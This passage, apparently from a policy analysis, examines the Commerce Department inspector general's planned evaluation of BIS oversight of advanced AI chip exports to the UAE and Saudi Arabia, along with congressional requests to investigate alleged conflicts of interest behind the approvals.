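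Rep. Kamlager-Dove called the letter a precursor to an investigation she planned to lead once Democrats regained the majority (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, 2026). A minority member can't issue subpoenas, so the OIG was one of the few bodies that could obtain records for her in the meantime.

On 2 December 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked Townsend to look at Nvidia too. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) reports that she asked him to broaden a "recently announced evaluation" of BIS's oversight of advanced computing chips. She wanted it to cover whether Lutnick told Kessler to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf, and whether Lutnick gave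 the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald confidential information about Nvidia or export controls. She also asked about any trades in Nvidia shares by Trump and his immediate family.

### The administration's answers

The White House has said that Witkoff and Sacks followed ethics rules, Chalfant reported. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that he hadn't discussed restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the President's family. According to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, he didn't answer when she asked whether Lutnick had. She and Meeks asked Lutnick the same question in August and requested a reply by 2 September. The denial Lutnick's spokesman gave CBS News was about investigations of Nvidia chips, not discussions of UAE restrictions.

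The Commerce Department justified the exports by saying they would promote American dominance in AI, in line with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. On this view, Gulf data centres will use some country's chips, and the United States gains if those chips are American.

The order of events is the main evidence for improper influence. Sheikh Tahnoon's firm invested days before Trump took office in January 2025, and the agreement on chips followed in May. That is a good reason to investigate, but the government might have approved the sale anyway. Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day, and none of the critics' letters mentions a similar investment by Humain. This suggests that a wider policy towards the Gulf explains at least part of the November decision. Such a policy doesn't explain the July easing, which left Saudi Arabia out.

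The easing may have had another reason. According to the headline of a Wall Street Journal article that Warren cites, the UAE was "rewarded" with chips for supporting the American war in Iran. If that is right, the administration eased export controls as a diplomatic favour. Warren could object that this is a poor reason to accept a risk of diversion, but it would be a policy choice rather than corruption.

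### What the OIG has agreed to examine

The Commerce Department OIG published its work plan on 12 March 2026, a month after the House letter. The stated objective of the OIG's Gulf project is to "determine whether BIS established adequate oversight measures for advanced computing exports" to the two countries.

The letter may have encouraged the OIG to choose the project, which no law required. But the House members had asked only about the UAE, and the OIG also included Saudi Arabia. That suggests the OIG was responding at least partly to the Commerce Department's announcement, which covered both countries.

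It isn't certain that this project is the evaluation Lofgren mentioned. No copy of the announcement memo has turned up, so that evaluation's date, scope and exact objective are unconfirmed. On 5 November 2026, the newest item on the OIG's publications list was its *FY 2026 Audit of the Department’s Compliance with Geospatial Data Act Requirements*, and none of the dozen most recent items announced a review of BIS. The OIG may therefore have announced the evaluation later that month, although a memo from the summer could have been further down the list.

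Lofgren described an evaluation of BIS's "oversight of advanced computing chips", which is probably the Gulf project in the work plan. The wording is close to that project's title, and the plan contains no other project on BIS. But the OIG said it expected to add projects, and it had reasons to after the reports about Megaspeed. It could also have started the Gulf project with a broader scope.

If they are the same, the objective probably hasn't changed much. In August 2026 the OIG began another project from the plan, on subsidies for chip factories. Commerce OIG's *Audit of NIST’s Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements* (2026), the memo announcing it, repeats the planned objective almost word for word. The Commerce OIG list shows the same close match for three more projects, on manufacturing awards, flood forecasting and a communications laboratory.

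### How much of the requests the objective covers

Commerce OIG set a narrower objective for its evaluation of the Gulf exports than for its audit of the factory subsidies. In the subsidy audit, it set out to determine whether the department's oversight was effective and whether recipients had used the money as the rules require. For the Gulf, it planned to determine only whether BIS had "established" adequate measures, which auditors could do without finding out whether G42 and Humain kept to their conditions.

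Suppose BIS required a report from G42 every three months, assigned two officers to read the reports and planned two visits a year. The OIG might reasonably call those measures adequate, but G42 could still file false reports, or the officers could be too busy to make the visits. BIS's record in China and Russia suggests that missed visits are a real possibility, so it would be better if the evaluators looked at more than the plans.

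The evaluators would also have to decide what "adequate" means. For China, the OIG could measure BIS against BIS's own deadlines for visits and paperwork. For the Gulf, it could use the licence conditions and the department's promise to monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but neither specifies how many visits are enough. The evaluators might instead ask whether BIS matched its measures to the risks it had identified. If BIS had read warnings about G42's ties to China and then applied the same measures to G42 and Humain, the evaluators could ask why.

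That would cover part of the House letter. To judge whether the measures fit the risks, evaluators would want any risk assessment BIS made before the sales and any objections from other departments. They would have less reason to examine who first proposed the licences. The OIG has the authority to find that out from Commerce's records, but it would probably need to widen the evaluation's objective first.

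The objective as written covers almost none of Lofgren's questions. Her question about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, concerns enforcement rather than the Gulf. But her question about whether the department tracks the investments of officials who decide on export controls would suit an ordinary audit. Auditors could list those officials, see whether anyone had checked their holdings, and look for cases where one should have stepped aside.

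Her question about the Trump family's trades would be much harder for the OIG to answer. Its authority depends on a connection to Commerce's programmes, and the family's brokerage accounts have little connection to them. She might have more success asking more narrowly whether anyone at Commerce discussed the family's investments while working on chip exports.

A broader review of BIS would at least fit the OIG's priorities. In October 2026 Commerce OIG grouped the department's most serious challenges under three headings, one of which was "Safeguarding National Security and American Business Interests." None of the previous year's three headings mentioned national security.

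### Why good safeguards wouldn't explain the approvals

Safeguards can be excellent even when the decision to approve a sale was corrupt. Suppose an official approved the chip sale to G42 as a favour to an investor, and BIS's staff then wrote strict conditions and enforced every one. An evaluation of the oversight measures would correctly be favourable. Conversely, an honest official could approve the sale for reasons of trade policy when BIS was too short of staff to monitor it.

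The timing makes it even harder to infer a motive from the safeguards. The critics' main allegation concerns Trump's decision in May 2025, and Commerce announced the conditions six months later. By then, BIS's staff may have been working out how to carry out a sale they had no power to prevent. Their files could show how carefully they did this without including anything about why Trump had agreed to the sale.

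Evaluators sometimes find suspicious facts that they cannot explain. In a recent audit of applicants for chip factory subsidies, the Commerce OIG found that the department had properly checked whether applicants were eligible. It also reported that the department had awarded nearly all of the announced money in 10 weeks, and that four companies had sent letters of support with similar wording. The OIG described these as potential risks to watch in later audits and did not address the motives of the applicants or officials. In the Gulf evaluation, it might similarly report that BIS approved a licence before finishing its risk assessment. That would be useful to know, but it would not explain the haste, which could result from a bribe, a summit or pressure from a superior.

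Investigators would need messages between Commerce and the White House, calendars, notes of meetings with Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives, and testimony from participants to establish why officials approved the exports. Commerce's OIG can get the department's copies of these records and question its employees. But the most important discussions may have taken place in the White House, which has no inspector general under the act. The administration could also claim privilege over some of what the OIG found, as happened in the review of the 2019 arms sales.

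Lofgren asked for one expanded evaluation, but the OIG would probably do better to keep the Gulf evaluation narrow and open a separate investigation of the alleged conflicts. The two kinds of work need different staff and different standards of proof, and the OIG already investigates individual officials for misuse of their positions. Separating them would also prevent a slow or blocked inquiry into motives from delaying findings about security at the data centres. However, the OIG might publish the evaluation and never open the investigation, and officials could then cite a favourable report as if it had cleared them of the alleged conflicts.

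Even the narrow evaluation could take one to two years. The OIG's evaluation of BIS's networks took about 13 months from start to publication, and its audit of approvals for China took 23. If the OIG began the Gulf evaluation in November 2026 and worked at a similar pace, it would publish the report between late 2027 and late 2028, when many of the 70,000 chips could already be running. The OIG could warn BIS sooner. While it was still evaluating the 2026 census test, it published three alerts about problems at the test sites.
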